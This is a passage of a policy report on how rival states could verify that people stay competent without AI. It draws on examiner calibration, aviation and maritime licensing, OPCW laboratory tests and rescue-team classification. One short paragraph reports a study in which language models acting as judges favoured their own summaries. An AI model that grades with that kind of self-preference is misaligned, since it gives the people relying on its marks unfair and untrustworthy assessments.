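|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 68% | 0.38 |
| Pair 2 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
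| Pair 3 | 70 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 80% | 66% | 0.41 |

For the first pair, the calculation is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), which gives 0.38. All three pairs agree on 80 recordings, but the second pair's agreement is more impressive because that pair passed only half the candidates. Landis and Koch (1977) proposed labels that many researchers still use. They called 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" agreement, but admitted that the divisions were arbitrary.

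Kappa can also fail to show that one examiner is more lenient than the other, which is the problem that worries rival states. In the third pair, A passes 20 people whom B fails, and B passes no one whom A fails, so A is clearly more lenient. Yet this pair has a slightly higher kappa than the first pair, whose disagreements go equally in both directions. Organisers should therefore report which examiner passed more people as well as how often the two agreed.

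Examiners from one country may agree closely with each other and still be too lenient, so the recordings and examiners have to come from every country in the agreement. Translation makes this harder because subtitles can convey what an operator said on the telephone but not how unsure they sounded.

#### Tasks that everyone takes

Calibration doesn't help if one country's scenarios are easier than another's. The chapter in which William Angoff described his method for setting pass marks is mostly about how to compare scores from different tests. A common solution is to include a few identical tasks, called anchors, in every version of the test.

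Suppose country A's crews pass 90% of their tests and country B's pass 75%. Both countries also test their crews on the same two faults, using the same simulator software, and a joint panel marks the recordings. If both groups pass about 80% of these anchor tasks, the crews are probably about equally good, and the gap probably comes from differences between the countries' ordinary tests. B's examiners can then mark recordings of A's ordinary tests. If they fail many more crews than A's examiners did, B marks more strictly. If they reach the same decisions, A's scenarios are probably easier.

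Anchor tasks leak more easily than others because organisers have to reuse them. All countries should run them in the same week, and organisers should replace some each year and keep others so that results can be compared from year to year.

### Unequal pass rates

Pass rates are easy to collect, but they depend on the candidates as well as the standard. In Britain, driving-test centres in remote parts of Scotland pass a much larger share of candidates than those in many big cities, although they all apply the same national standard. Quiet roads may make the test easier there, or the candidates may have had more practice.

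The error rates from the 60-person sampling plan show how large the effect can be. Under that plan, 95% of competent people and 30% of incompetent people pass. If 95% of country A's operators are competent, about 92% of all its operators will pass. If 80% of country B's operators are competent, 82% of all its operators will pass. Both countries face the same standard, so the gap of roughly ten points comes entirely from the difference in the share of operators who are competent.

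Equal pass rates can be just as misleading. If B's examiners passed 79% of incompetent people instead of 30%, B would also have a pass rate of about 92%. An agreement that treated unequal pass rates as a breach would encourage B to make its examiners more lenient in this way.

Comparing examiners within one pool is more informative if the testing body assigns candidates to them at random. If 85% of all candidates pass, an examiner who tests 100 people will usually pass between 78 and 92 of them. One who passes 98 is probably more lenient than the others, so a colleague should re-mark some of the recordings. Without random assignment, the high pass rate might instead come from a very good training school nearby.

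### Letting AI mark the tests

An AI examiner could apply one standard in every country, mark every recording and never get tired. The most relevant evidence comes from medical schools, where students demonstrate practical skills in front of an examiner.

Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Is AI the Future of Evaluation in Medical Education?*, had ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash mark videos of medical students carrying out four procedures. The AI systems marked surgical knot tying much more generously than the human examiners did, with an average score of 16.1 compared with 10.4. For urinary catheter insertion, the averages were almost the same, but the marks for individual steps differed. The AI systems agreed with the examiners more on visible steps than on those that depended on sound, which would be a serious weakness in a control room where much of the work happens by telephone.

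In *Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews*, Geathers and colleagues (2025) had four AI models score transcripts of students interviewing patients. On a five-point scale, the models matched the experts' marks exactly only 27% to 44% of the time, and came within one point 67% to 87% of the time. GPT-4o's scores were very consistent across repeated runs, so its errors tended to recur.

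Both studies used models that are now well behind the best, and newer ones would probably do better. Organisers would have to check any AI examiner on the same recordings as the human examiners, both before using it and after every update, because an update could change the pass mark in every country at once.

Even a more accurate AI examiner would undermine the test, which is supposed to establish that people can manage without AI. If only an AI can tell whether a crew did well, the country has lost the ability to judge the work, even if its crews can still do it. An AI examiner might also favour crews that do what an AI would have recommended. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that language models asked to judge summaries tended to prefer their own. A crew that found a different but safe way to restore power could lose marks for it. And the country that supplied the model would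 have some control over its rival's results.

AI could still help choose which recordings a second person should mark. Human examiners should decide before they see the AI's score, because the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment often followed wrong suggestions. Much of the scoring doesn't need AI, since ordinary simulator software can record when power came back and whether the voltage stayed within limits.

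### Accepting another country's licence

Most countries can't calibrate their examiners with everyone else's, so they need some other reason to trust a foreign certificate. Under mutual recognition, each country accepts the other's certificates because both have promised to meet the same minimum standard. Alternatively, a country can audit the authority that issues the certificates and accept them only if it is satisfied. Governments often do both.

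Aviation relies heavily on mutual recognition. The Chicago Convention of 1944 obliges its members to accept a pilot's licence from the country where the aircraft is registered, if that country's requirements meet the international minimum. A Pakistani pilot can therefore fly a Pakistani airliner to London without taking a British test. To fly a British-registered airliner, the pilot would need a British licence or Britain's formal acceptance of the Pakistani one.

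The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, sets the minimum standards and has also audited governments since 1999. Its auditors work through a long list of questions about a country's aviation laws, inspectors, licensing procedures and so on, but they don't test the country's pilots. ICAO publishes the share of satisfactory answers.

#### Pakistan's pilot licences

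In May 2020 a Pakistan International Airlines (PIA) airliner crashed in Karachi and killed 97 of the 99 people on board. When Pakistan's aviation minister presented the first findings to parliament in June, he also announced that about 260 of the country's 860 active pilots hadn't taken their licensing exams themselves.

The suspicion began before the crash, when investigators looking into a 2018 accident noticed that a pilot's exam was dated on a public holiday, when no exam could have taken place. Inquiries then found other pilots who had supposedly taken written exams on days when they were flying. The allegations mainly concerned these written exams, so they didn't show that all 260 pilots were unable to fly. Pakistan later cancelled 50 licences and suspended 32, far fewer than the minister's figure suggested.

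Other countries acted without waiting to find out which pilots were competent. Vietnam grounded the Pakistani pilots who worked for its airlines. The EU's aviation safety agency suspended PIA's permission to fly to Europe from 1 July 2020, and Britain barred the airline too. Two weeks later, the US Federal Aviation Administration downgraded its rating of Pakistan's regulator, which it had previously judged to meet international standards.

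ICAO withdrew its serious concern about Pakistan's licensing in early 2022, but the European bans lasted years longer. The EU lifted its ban on 29 November 2024, after almost four and a half years. Britain took Pakistan off its list of banned carriers in July 2025, about five years after the announcement.

Five outside examiners who each tested 200 pilots a year could have retested all 860 within a year. That would have protected competent pilots from suspicion, but it probably wouldn't have ended the bans. The EU agency also doubted PIA's safety management and Pakistan's ability to supervise its airlines, and testing individual pilots couldn't resolve those doubts. An agreement on AI should likewise treat doubtful certificates, which can be remedied by retesting people, separately from a failing authority, which takes much longer to fix.

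#### The same English certificate from different tests

Mutual recognition can also fail without fraud. Pilots on international flights must speak English, or the language used by the ground station, well enough to deal with unexpected events by radio. The minimum is Level 4 on ICAO's six-level scale. Each country decides which tests to accept, so two pilots with Level 4 on their licences may have taken very different tests.

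In *A Survey of Aviation English Tests* (2010), Alderson asked test providers for evidence of quality and concluded that "we can have little confidence" in the reliability and validity of several tests. In *Aviation English Research Project* (2017), published by Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, Clark reported that British pilots and controllers doubted whether everyone with a Level 4 certificate spoke English at that level. These doubts are weaker evidence than blind re-marking, since a controller may struggle to understand a pilot because of a bad radio or an unfamiliar accent. Neither study measured how many pilots had the wrong level.

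ICAO has published recordings of speakers with agreed levels so that examiners can practise marking them. Calibration needs shared material like this, but a country can accept a test without showing that its examiners give those recordings the right marks.

### Auditing the authority that issues the certificate

Shipping has experimented more with checking the issuers of certificates. Under the STCW convention, a country is supposed to evaluate the training and certification behind a foreign certificate before recognising it. The Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore (2026), for example, evaluates the other country's system and then signs an undertaking with that country's government.

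The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, publishes a list, known in the industry as the "White List", of countries it has confirmed as complying with its convention on training, certification and watchkeeping (STCW). According to IMO's *Comprehensive review of the STCW Convention and Code*, amendments adopted in 1995 require countries to send IMO detailed information about how they carry out the convention. Experts from member countries review it, and IMO's Maritime Safety Committee decides whether to confirm the country. IMO's *Parties to the International Convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping* (2016) explains that other countries may then accept its certificates "in principle", and that many require a country to be on the list first.

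Countries have to send further reports at intervals, and the committee is supposed to review the list and remove those that don't. IMO's *Communication of information in accordance with the 1978 STCW Convention, as amended* (2019) disclosed that the committee had never carried out that review. IMO's staff worked out that enforcing the deadlines would cut the list from 129 countries to 54. North Korea would have stayed on it, but Britain, Canada, Norway and the Philippines would have been removed.

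Norway's report was late or still under review, but it is hard to believe that this made Norway's ship's officers less competent than North Korea's. The longer list was not much of a guide to either paperwork or competence. The shorter list would have been a better guide to which states had done their paperwork, but not necessarily to whose officers could handle a ship.

IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that in 2026 the committee added San Marino to the list and accepted further reports from 13 countries, including Britain, France and North Korea.

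#### The EU and the Philippines

The EU makes its own checks, and in 2006 inspectors from the European Maritime Safety Agency began auditing the Philippines, one of the world's largest sources of seafarers. According to The Manila Times' *Trajectory of Philippine STCW legislation and policy* (2026), the deficiencies they found persisted for more than ten years, during which Philippine lawmakers blamed the division of responsibility among several government bodies. In 2014 a new law made a single agency responsible for carrying out the convention.

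The law followed an audit the previous October that had put recognition at risk. The foreign secretary told ambassadors across the EU to campaign for more time, and the country got it, according to the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *DFA Obtains European Reprieve for Filipino Seafarers*.

Another inspection, from 24 February to 12 March 2020, again found deficiencies, according to RPN Radio's *Time to seriously heed issues raised in European Commission audit*. In December 2021 the European Commission warned that it would withdraw recognition unless the Philippines took serious measures. About 50,000 Filipinos were working on EU-flagged ships. Withdrawal wouldn't have removed them all at once. A Commission spokeswoman told the German broadcaster DW that existing certificates would remain valid until they expired, for up to five years.

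On 31 March 2023 the Commission decided to continue recognising the certificates. MarineLink's *Industry Welcomes EU's Decision on Filipino Seafarer Certificates* (2023) attributes the decision to the Philippines' efforts to comply, particularly in monitoring and evaluating training. But The Maritime Executive's *EU Drops Proposed Ban of Filipino Seafarers Over Training Deficiencies* (2023) reports that concerns remained about the teaching at private schools, and the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *Statement on the EU's Decision to Continue to Recognize Seafarer Certificates* (2023) notes that the extension came with conditions.

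A manager at a Philippine crewing agency gave RPN Radio a different explanation: European shipowners couldn't do without the crews. No public evidence shows that he had inside knowledge of the decision, and the Philippines had made real changes. Still, this outcome came 17 years after the first audit, and a threat to reject certificates is less convincing when the country making it needs the people who hold them. A country that relied on a rival's AI-run ports or power exports could be in the same position.

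The audits put pressure on the Philippines to reform, which IMO's list had not done. But they examined how the country taught, supervised and certified its seafarers, and a badly run school can still produce a good officer.

#### Forged certificates

Some seafarers avoid the schools and exams by buying forged certificates. IMO's *Sub-Committee on Human Element, Training and Watchkeeping, 11th session (HTW 11)* (2025) mentions reports of more than 150 fraudulent certificate cases detected in 2023 and 2024. MRA Online's *Fake seafarer documentation remains a concern* covers a later set of reports, from 2024 to January 2026, and its breakdown adds up to 122 documents. The two periods overlap, so the figures shouldn't be added together.

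Honduras, the Cook Islands and Panama were the supposed issuers in 73 of the 122 forgery cases. This isn't evidence that their exams are worse, because the forgers only copied their certificates. Almost 60% of the cases involved certificates of competency, the main licences for officers, and some of the others involved certificates for work on oil, chemical and gas tankers.

These numbers are tiny for a workforce estimated at 2.57 million in MarineLink's *BIMCO, ICS Report Warns of Possible Shortage of STCW Certified Officers* (2026), but nobody knows how many forgeries go undetected. In the European Commission's *Union submission to the International Maritime Organization's 108th Maritime Safety Committee* (2024), the EU and its members said reported cases were rising each year, but they couldn't tell whether forgery was becoming more common or detection was improving. They believed the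 problem was widespread and underreported.

Most of the 122 forgeries were discovered when someone emailed the authority named on the certificate. Forgers have adapted to such checks. The EU's submission describes forged certificates, some sold for more than $6,000, that have working links to fake verification websites. It also describes emails that seem to come from the real authority. Anyone checking a certificate therefore needs to get the authority's address from somewhere other than the certificate.

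Under mutual recognition, an authority can issue a genuine certificate on the basis of a forged foreign one, and IMO's *Fraudulent Certificates* refers to reports of this. Emailing the authority that issued the new certificate would then confirm that it is real. An unaided test would catch someone who bought the forgery and can't do the job, even if they now hold genuine certificates, but it wouldn't catch a competent person with a forged certificate.

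A shared database could make forgery harder. IMO's *Template and additional information for the submission of proposals for phase 2* (2025) lists a gap in the convention, which has no specific requirements for checking certificates in real time. Meanwhile, The Maritime Executive's *The ITF Endorses a Global Seafarer Certification Network* reports that the international federation of transport unions has joined the industry's own verification platform, which the shipowners' association and Lloyd's Register developed.

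#### The review of the convention

That gap is one of more than 400 that IMO's members found in a review of the whole convention. They finished listing the gaps in February 2025 and have begun drafting amendments, starting with the chapters on deck and engine-room crew. IMO expects the Maritime Safety Committee to consider the revised text for approval in 2029 or 2030 but hasn't set a date for adoption.

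Several of the gaps concern equal standards. The convention's tables of required skills use verbs inconsistently, including in the criteria for judging whether someone is competent. IMO members also disagree over how much time at sea a trainee officer can replace with time in a simulator. IMO's *Report to the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) records that some members valued the range of emergencies a simulator can offer, while others wanted evidence that it was equivalent to experience on board. If countries set different limits, the same certificate will represent different amounts of practice.

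Members are also redesigning the oversight of the convention, after concluding in 2025 that the current system was "not sustainable in the long-term". They plan to merge it with IMO's general audits of member states. One option is to lengthen the cycle from five years to nine, and members are considering grades or a changeable status for countries on the list. Employers could learn more from grades than from a country's presence on the list. But a country's training could get much worse in nine years, especially if AI took over much of the work on its ships.

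### What a paper audit misses, and what direct tests would cost

An audit of an authority can show that it has laws, examiners, a syllabus and a way to investigate complaints. These are worth checking because a weakness in any of them can affect everyone the authority certifies. But American assessors had accepted Pakistan's licensing system, and people there still got licences without sitting the exams.

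Port inspectors saw a similar gap between documents and practice during a late 2025 campaign on how ships treat ballast water, which can carry invasive species. Maritime Professional reports that ships generally had the right plans and certificates, but that inspectors often found problems with the equipment or with crews' knowledge of the procedures. The inspectors could detect these problems because they were on board with the crew, whereas an auditor in a ministry sees only the plans and certificates.

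Testing everyone directly would cost far more than paper audits, which is the usual defence of those audits. If all 2.57 million seafarers took an outside test every five years, and one examiner could test 200 people a year, the tests would require about 2,570 full-time examiners, plus simulators, travel and replacements for the crew members being tested.

Testing a sample would be much cheaper. Testing sixty recent graduates a year from each of the 129 countries on the 2019 list would take 7,740 tests, enough work for about 39 examiners. The inspectors would have to choose the graduates themselves, from many schools. The results would reveal a country where a fifth of new officers were incompetent, but probably not one where a few had bought forgeries. Auditors could then concentrate on the countries whose graduates did badly and look for the cause, which a failed test can't identify.

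## How treaties on shipping and chemical weapons test competence

A port inspector can already make a foreign ship's officer demonstrate a skill on the spot, and military chemists from China, Iran and Russia take the same hidden-sample tests as American ones. Nobody yet tests sixty new officers a year from every seafaring country, but the terms on which states accepted the existing tests are a useful guide to what rivals might accept for AI.

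### Testing a foreign crew in port

Regulation I/4 of the STCW convention gives inspectors the power to test a foreign crew. Paris MoU's *Certification of Seafarers and Manning Requirements according to the STCW Convention* (2024) sets out how inspectors in its region should use that power. They first check that everyone who needs a certificate has one, that it suits the ship and the person's job, and that the flag state (the country that registers the ship) has endorsed it where necessary. The initial inspection also covers crew numbers and rest records, but it doesn't require crew members to demonstrate their skills.

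Article X of IMO's *International Convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping for Seafarers 1978* (1978) requires an inspector to accept a certificate unless the inspector has clear grounds to believe that someone obtained it by fraud or that it belongs to another person. A low opinion of the school that trained the officer isn't enough. If the flag state is missing from IMO's list of complying countries, the inspector should look more closely, but still needs separate clear grounds to test competence.

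Those grounds must suggest that the crew isn't maintaining watchkeeping or security standards, and they must come from something that has happened. Regulation I/4 lists a collision or grounding, an illegal discharge from the ship, erratic or unsafe manoeuvring, and any other operation of the ship that endangers people, property or the environment. The last category gives an inspector some room for judgement.

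Once there are clear grounds, the inspector can ask a seafarer to demonstrate the relevant skill at the place of duty, usually the bridge or the engine room. This can include responding to an emergency, within the seafarer's level of responsibility. The skill has to relate to the event that prompted the test, so a grounding justifies a test of navigation but probably not of firefighting. The inspector may use only the methods and criteria in part A of the STCW Code, which is the mandatory part.

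Suppose a cargo ship strays into the wrong lane of a busy strait and then calls at Rotterdam. The second officer has a valid certificate, but when an inspector on the bridge asks the officer to use the radar to work out whether an approaching ship is on a collision course, the officer can't do it. According to the Paris MoU instruction, a failure like this could mean either that the officer lacks the skill or that they don't know this particular equipment. If the equipment is unfamiliar, an hour with the manual might be enough, but if the officer lacks the skill, the ship might need a different officer.

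The radar stays on during this test, so the officer isn't working unaided. But the Code's table of skills for watch officers includes fixing a ship's position from landmarks and from the stars. After a grounding, an inspector could arguably ask the officer to fix the ship's position without satellite navigation, which would be an unaided test under an existing treaty.

#### When a failure keeps the ship in port

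A failed demonstration doesn't automatically stop a ship from sailing. The instruction lists five deficiencies that may justify detention:

- A seafarer has no valid certificate, no dispensation and no proof of having applied for an endorsement.
- The crew doesn't meet the flag state's safe staffing requirement.
- The watches on the bridge or in the engine room don't meet the flag state's requirements.
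- A watch has nobody qualified to operate equipment essential to safe navigation, safety radio or the prevention of pollution.
- The ship can't provide rested people who are fit for duty for the first watch of the voyage and those that follow.

Failing a test isn't on the list, so the inspector in Rotterdam would have to argue that an officer who can't use the radar leaves the watch without a qualified person, and that this is dangerous. If the ship doesn't correct the problem and the danger is real, IMO's convention requires the port state to keep it from sailing until the danger is gone. A separate treaty on ship safety, SOLAS, lets port states hold a ship whose crew don't know essential safety procedures.

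The flag state gets some protection in return. The inspector must immediately inform the ship's master and the flag state's consul or nearest diplomat, in writing, what the deficiencies are and why they are considered dangerous. The port state must report its actions to IMO, and a ship that it unduly delays is entitled to compensation. Staying out of the convention doesn't exempt a country's ships from inspection, because port states may not treat them more favourably than members' ships.

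These terms suit rivals quite well. The inspected side knows the criteria in advance, and an inspector who abuses the power may cost their own government money. But port states have an advantage that few AI inspectors would share, because the ship comes to them. A country can refuse entry to a ship that won't accept inspection, but it can't use that threat to inspect a foreign grid control room.

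The requirement for clear grounds is the bigger weakness for detecting lost skill. A collision may be the first sign that a crew can't navigate, and testing the crew afterward is too late to prevent it. Officers on a ship with reliable automation could forget a great deal without causing any of the listed events. Inspectors also can't use these tests to estimate how many seafarers are competent, because the people tested are on ships that have already had trouble. Even the 2022 port inspection campaign on STCW didn't require demonstrations from a random sample.

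### The exemption for warships

Article III of the IMO convention exempts people serving on warships, naval auxiliaries and other state-owned or state-operated ships that do only non-commercial government work. It also exempts those on fishing vessels, private yachts and primitive wooden ships. A state must still make sure that the crews of its own government ships meet the convention's requirements "so far as is reasonable and practicable", using measures that don't impair the ships' operations. In practice the state decides what is practicable, and no foreign inspector checks.

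Exempt crews can lack the skills that a competence test would check. In 2017 two American destroyers, the USS *Fitzgerald* and the USS *John S. McCain*, collided with merchant ships, and 17 sailors died. In early 2018 the US Navy tested 164 junior officers who had qualified to take charge of a ship's bridge. According to Defense News, which obtained an internal message about the results, the Navy had no concerns about 27 officers, some concerns about 108 and significant concerns about 29. Many struggled to get their ship out of danger when a collision was imminent.

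The Navy deserves credit for these tests, but it ran them voluntarily after two fatal accidents, and no other country could have required them. An AI agreement that copied Article III would exempt the armed forces, and therefore the decisions on nuclear weapons that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping said in 2024 should stay under human control.

### Chemists who take the same test as their rivals

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty that bans chemical weapons. When its inspectors collect soil, water or blood, for example after an alleged attack, they need laboratories whose results all sides will trust. The OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* explains that any laboratory in a member state can apply to do this work. It must have an accredited quality system and regularly pass proficiency tests on samples whose contents it isn't told. The OPCW tests laboratories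 separately on environmental and biomedical samples.

#### The 58th environmental test

Governments had to nominate laboratories by 26 September for the test that began in October 2025, with the approval of their national authority for the treaty. The OPCW (2025) call for nominations also required laboratories that had made errors in their previous test to explain the cause and the remedy before taking part again.

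A South Korean defence laboratory prepared the samples and was due to ship them on 24 October. It had added seven chemicals, including thiodiglycol, which is both an ingredient and a breakdown product of mustard gas. Each laboratory had to find the chemicals and submit data to support each identification. A scientist quoted in *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*, from Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, describes having 15 days from opening the samples to report the result, and working weekends to meet the deadline.

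A Spanish defence laboratory evaluated the reports. OPCW staff discussed the preliminary results with the participants on 10 February 2026, and the participants then had two weeks to comment and to say whether they accepted their evaluation. On 19 March the OPCW (2026) announced the ratings of the 25 regular participants:

| Rating | Chemicals identified with sufficient data | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|
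| A | All seven | 12 |
| B | Six | 8 |
| C | Four or five | 3 |
| D | Three or fewer | 2 |

Five more laboratories took part on a trial basis and received no rating, which let them practise without risking a bad grade.

The OPCW published every laboratory's name next to its result. Laboratories from the United States, Russia, China, Iran, India and Pakistan earned an A. Several were military, including one that belongs to Russia's defence ministry and another at China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences. A second Russian laboratory with an A is part of an institute the EU sanctioned in 2020 over the poisoning of opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down also earned an A on the same test.

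The biomedical tests can be even more politically awkward. A 2025 test used two nerve agents of the Novichok family, which Soviet scientists developed, and two of their breakdown products (OPCW 2025). Britain accuses Russia of using a Novichok agent in Salisbury in 2018. Britain's Porton Down, two Russian laboratories and three American laboratories each found all four chemicals.

#### A correct answer without enough proof

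Hungary's military laboratory reported all seven chemicals in the 58th test and still got a D, because its data weren't sufficient to prove any of them. This was an extreme case of a common problem. Together, the 25 regular participants didn't get credit for 28 identifications. In 23 of those cases they had named the right chemical but hadn't proved it well enough, and in the other five they hadn't reported the chemical at all.

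So the OPCW requires a laboratory to get the right answer and show an outsider in writing how it got there, which makes lucky guesses much less useful. A test for intelligence analysts, whose work has no visible result, could likewise give them a case with a known answer and mark the reasoning as well as the conclusion.

It also means that the evaluator's judgement matters. Which chemicals were added is a matter of fact, but laboratories can disagree about whether a set of measurements is sufficient, so the right to comment has a practical purpose.

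The ratings also depend heavily on which chemicals the organisers choose. Five of the eight laboratories with a B lost their point on the same chemical, so without it there would have been 17 A's instead of 12. In the 2025 biomedical test, 22 of 24 regular participants got an A. Ratings within one test are easy to compare because every laboratory had the same task, but a fall from A to B between tests may only mean that the second was harder.

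#### Rivals as graders

Laboratories in the network take turns preparing samples and evaluating reports. Under a tentative schedule from the OPCW (2025), a Chinese laboratory would evaluate the April 2026 test, and Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, would evaluate the October 2026 test.

Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* describes an earlier test in which Livermore took part and a Chinese military laboratory evaluated the reports. The samples were hand sanitiser and body oil, supposedly from two poisoning victims. Livermore found all six chemicals and got an A, as did 18 of the other 21 laboratories. Three of the A's Livermore had earned over 11 years were for evaluating other laboratories' reports.

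One good mark from a Chinese laboratory doesn't prove that rivals always grade fairly. But a biased evaluator has little room to favor or punish a participant, because OPCW staff run the test, know which chemicals are in the samples and hear the participants' objections. The evaluator must also satisfy the OPCW to earn its own A. Examiners in a control-room test would have more discretion.

#### Keeping and losing designation

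To keep its designation, a laboratory must normally take part in a test once every calendar year, and its last three ratings must be three A's, or two A's and a B, according to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026). After a bad result, the OPCW can suspend the laboratory or withdraw its designation, and in either case it stops sending the laboratory real samples.

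In March 2026 there were 29 designated laboratories for environmental samples in 24 countries, and four of them were suspended. The suspended laboratories are presumably those in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, the only four whose published ratings show a C or D in their last three tests. Three of those countries are American allies, while the Iranian, Chinese and Russian laboratories had only A's. This is some evidence that the grades reflect the quality of the laboratories' work rather than their countries' alliances.

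The rules were once harsher. OPCW's *Designation of Laboratories for the Analysis of Authentic Samples* (1998) provided for withdrawing a laboratory's designation after a single C or D, or after a second B in three tests. Guidelines adopted in 2000 added temporary suspension, which lets a good laboratory recover from one bad test.

Under OPCW's *Designation of Laboratories for the Analysis of Authentic Biomedical Samples* (2015), a laboratory immediately loses its designation if it colludes, falsifies results or reports a chemical that isn't there. A laboratory that only misses a chemical loses a grade or, at worst, is suspended. The harsher penalty for false positives makes sense because a false positive in a real investigation could lead to a false accusation of chemical warfare. In the 2025 biomedical test, one laboratory reported two chemicals that weren't in the samples and got an F.

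Real work can sometimes replace a test. When the OPCW sends a designated laboratory samples from an investigation, it includes control samples whose contents it already knows. Under OPCW's *Additional Guidelines on the Designation of Laboratories* (2015), a laboratory that analyses all the samples satisfactorily can receive an A for the next proficiency test, provided the work was at least as demanding as a test. Member states introduced this rule because the tests burdened laboratories already busy with real cases. Control samples also show how well a laboratory does its actual job, which a separate test can't do.

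### Why the laboratory tests transfer only in part

An A from the OPCW shows that one of a country's laboratories can help the OPCW investigate other people, not that the country has given up chemical weapons. A competence clause would instead test the party under inspection, which has much more to lose than a laboratory helping the inspectors.

Laboratories volunteer because designation brings prestige, a role in important investigations, and access to a network that shares methods and expertise. A state that fails loses some of this but doesn't have to give up anything it uses for its own defence. Passing doesn't put it at a disadvantage either, since skill in detecting nerve agents is useful to any army. A power company under a delegation limit would have to pay people to practise work that an AI does better and more cheaply, so it would have a much stronger reason to cheat or leave the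 agreement.

The tests also measure a team together with its equipment. Livermore uses about 20 scientists and many sophisticated instruments. The designation rules cover accreditation and results but don't limit how much of the analysis software may do. As chemists hand more of their analysis to AI, a laboratory could keep earning A's while its staff lost the ability to interpret the data themselves. To test the chemists' unaided skill, the OPCW would have to specify the permitted software and send someone to check.

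Nobody from the OPCW currently watches the work. A laboratory could secretly ask another for help, particularly in a country with two or three of them. The penalty for collusion is severe, but it can be enforced only if someone notices. Control samples reduce the danger a little because a laboratory that relied on help would also need it in real investigations.

The precedent still holds despite these differences. Since the 1990s, when the OPCW had designated only seven laboratories, governments that accuse one another of serious crimes have repeatedly accepted a common hidden test, evaluation by a rival, and published grades.

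### Rescue teams under observation for 36 hours

After major earthquakes in Mexico in 1985 and Armenia in 1988, foreign rescue teams arrived with very different levels of skill, and some got in the way. Countries that send or receive such teams set up the International Search and Rescue Advisory Group (INSARAG) in 1991, with the UN's humanitarian office as its secretariat. The UN General Assembly endorsed INSARAG's guidelines in 2002, and the group has classified teams since 2005.

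A team volunteers with its government's support, submits documents about its organisation and training, and then takes part in an exercise. The guidelines define each class by what the team must be able to do. A "heavy" team can work around the clock at two collapsed buildings at once for ten days, while a "medium" team can work at one for seven. A heavy team's exercise lasts at least 36 hours. The team has to mobilise, pass through a simulated border, find victims, break through concrete, treat trapped people, and leave.

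Experienced rescuers from other countries' teams follow along with a checklist. Teams from the United States, Russia and China have all been tested this way. Classification lasts five years, after which the team must be tested again. INSARAG lists classified teams in a public directory. A team that fails isn't classified, or may lose the classification it already has. It can still offer to help after an earthquake, but the affected country has less reason to accept.

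This is the existing arrangement closest to a full-team competence test. Observers watch people work, and the exercise lasts long enough to tire them, so a team can't pass by relying on one good leader. It also makes the 72-hour proposal for working without AI look more practical, at least to organise.

However, a team knows the date of the exercise months ahead, usually has an experienced mentor to help it prepare, and can bring its best people. A pass therefore shows what the team can do when it is ready. This is a reasonable test because the team would have some hours to assemble before flying to a real disaster.

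### Nuclear crews reviewed by other operators

The 1986 Chernobyl disaster persuaded nuclear companies that an accident at one plant would harm every company. In 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), whose members run nearly all the world's commercial nuclear power plants, including those in the United States, Russia, China and Iran. WANO sends teams of experienced staff from other operators to review each plant. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, it shortened the usual interval between reviews from six years to four.

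During a review, the team watches some of the plant's control-room crews deal with faults in a simulator, looking at how the operators monitor the reactor, communicate, follow procedures and make decisions. The team reports strengths and areas for improvement to the plant's managers, who are expected to act on them. WANO can press a company's leadership to fix a problem, but it can't take away an operator's licence or shut a plant down.

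WANO keeps its reports confidential. Plants have more reason to be open about their weaknesses when the findings won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, and reviewers can be blunt. This probably makes the reviews better at improving safety, but it also makes them nearly useless as proof to an outsider, because a rival government can learn that a review took place without learning how the crews did. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which also reviews nuclear plants, releases its reports after 90 days unless the government concerned objects.

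WANO's regional structure limits how often rival countries examine each other. Its Moscow centre serves mostly plants with Russian-designed reactors, including Iran's Bushehr plant. Review teams can include people from other regions, but a country that distrusted Russia might still want to choose some of the reviewers.

### The four arrangements compared

| | Ships' crews | Chemical laboratories | Rescue teams | Nuclear plant crews |
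|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is tested | Individual seafarers on foreign ships | Laboratory teams with their instruments | Whole rescue teams | Control-room crews |
| Who examines | Inspectors from the port state | OPCW staff, with help from other countries' laboratories | Rescuers from other countries' teams | Staff from other nuclear operators |
| What triggers a test | Clear grounds, such as a collision | An application, then a yearly duty | An application, then every five years | A regular review, usually every four years |
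| What failure costs | More training or a replacement, and possibly detention of the ship | Suspension or loss of designation | No classification, or loss of it | Pressure to improve |
| What is published | Inspection results and detentions, but not individuals' marks | Each laboratory's name and rating | A list of classified teams | No detailed results |
| Are armed forces covered? | No, warships are exempt | Yes, if their laboratories volunteer | Yes, if their teams volunteer | No, only commercial plants |

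Only the shipping rules let a foreign official test someone whose government didn't ask for it, and the official needs evidence of trouble first. The other arrangements test people on a schedule, but rely on organisations that want to take part. An agreement to limit AI would need regular tests of organisations that might prefer to avoid them, and none of the four arrangements provides for that.

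Armed forces take part in some of these arrangements despite the warship exemption. Military laboratories take the OPCW's tests, and Austria's classified rescue team is an army unit. In both cases the unit demonstrates a skill that its government is happy to advertise, and reveals little about how it would fight. No government in these four arrangements has agreed to let a rival watch an air-defence crew work unaided, for example.

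## Writing and inspecting a competence clause for AI delegation

No treaty in force requires a state to show a rival that its staff can do their work without AI. The most detailed proposals for AI treaties don't include a test of this either, so the clause and the inspection in this section are hypothetical.

### What the published plans would check

The plans from 2025 and 2026 focus on chips, data centres and AI models. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would move nearly all AI chips into monitored facilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's work covers ways to locate chips, check that they aren't training large models, and certify tests of models.

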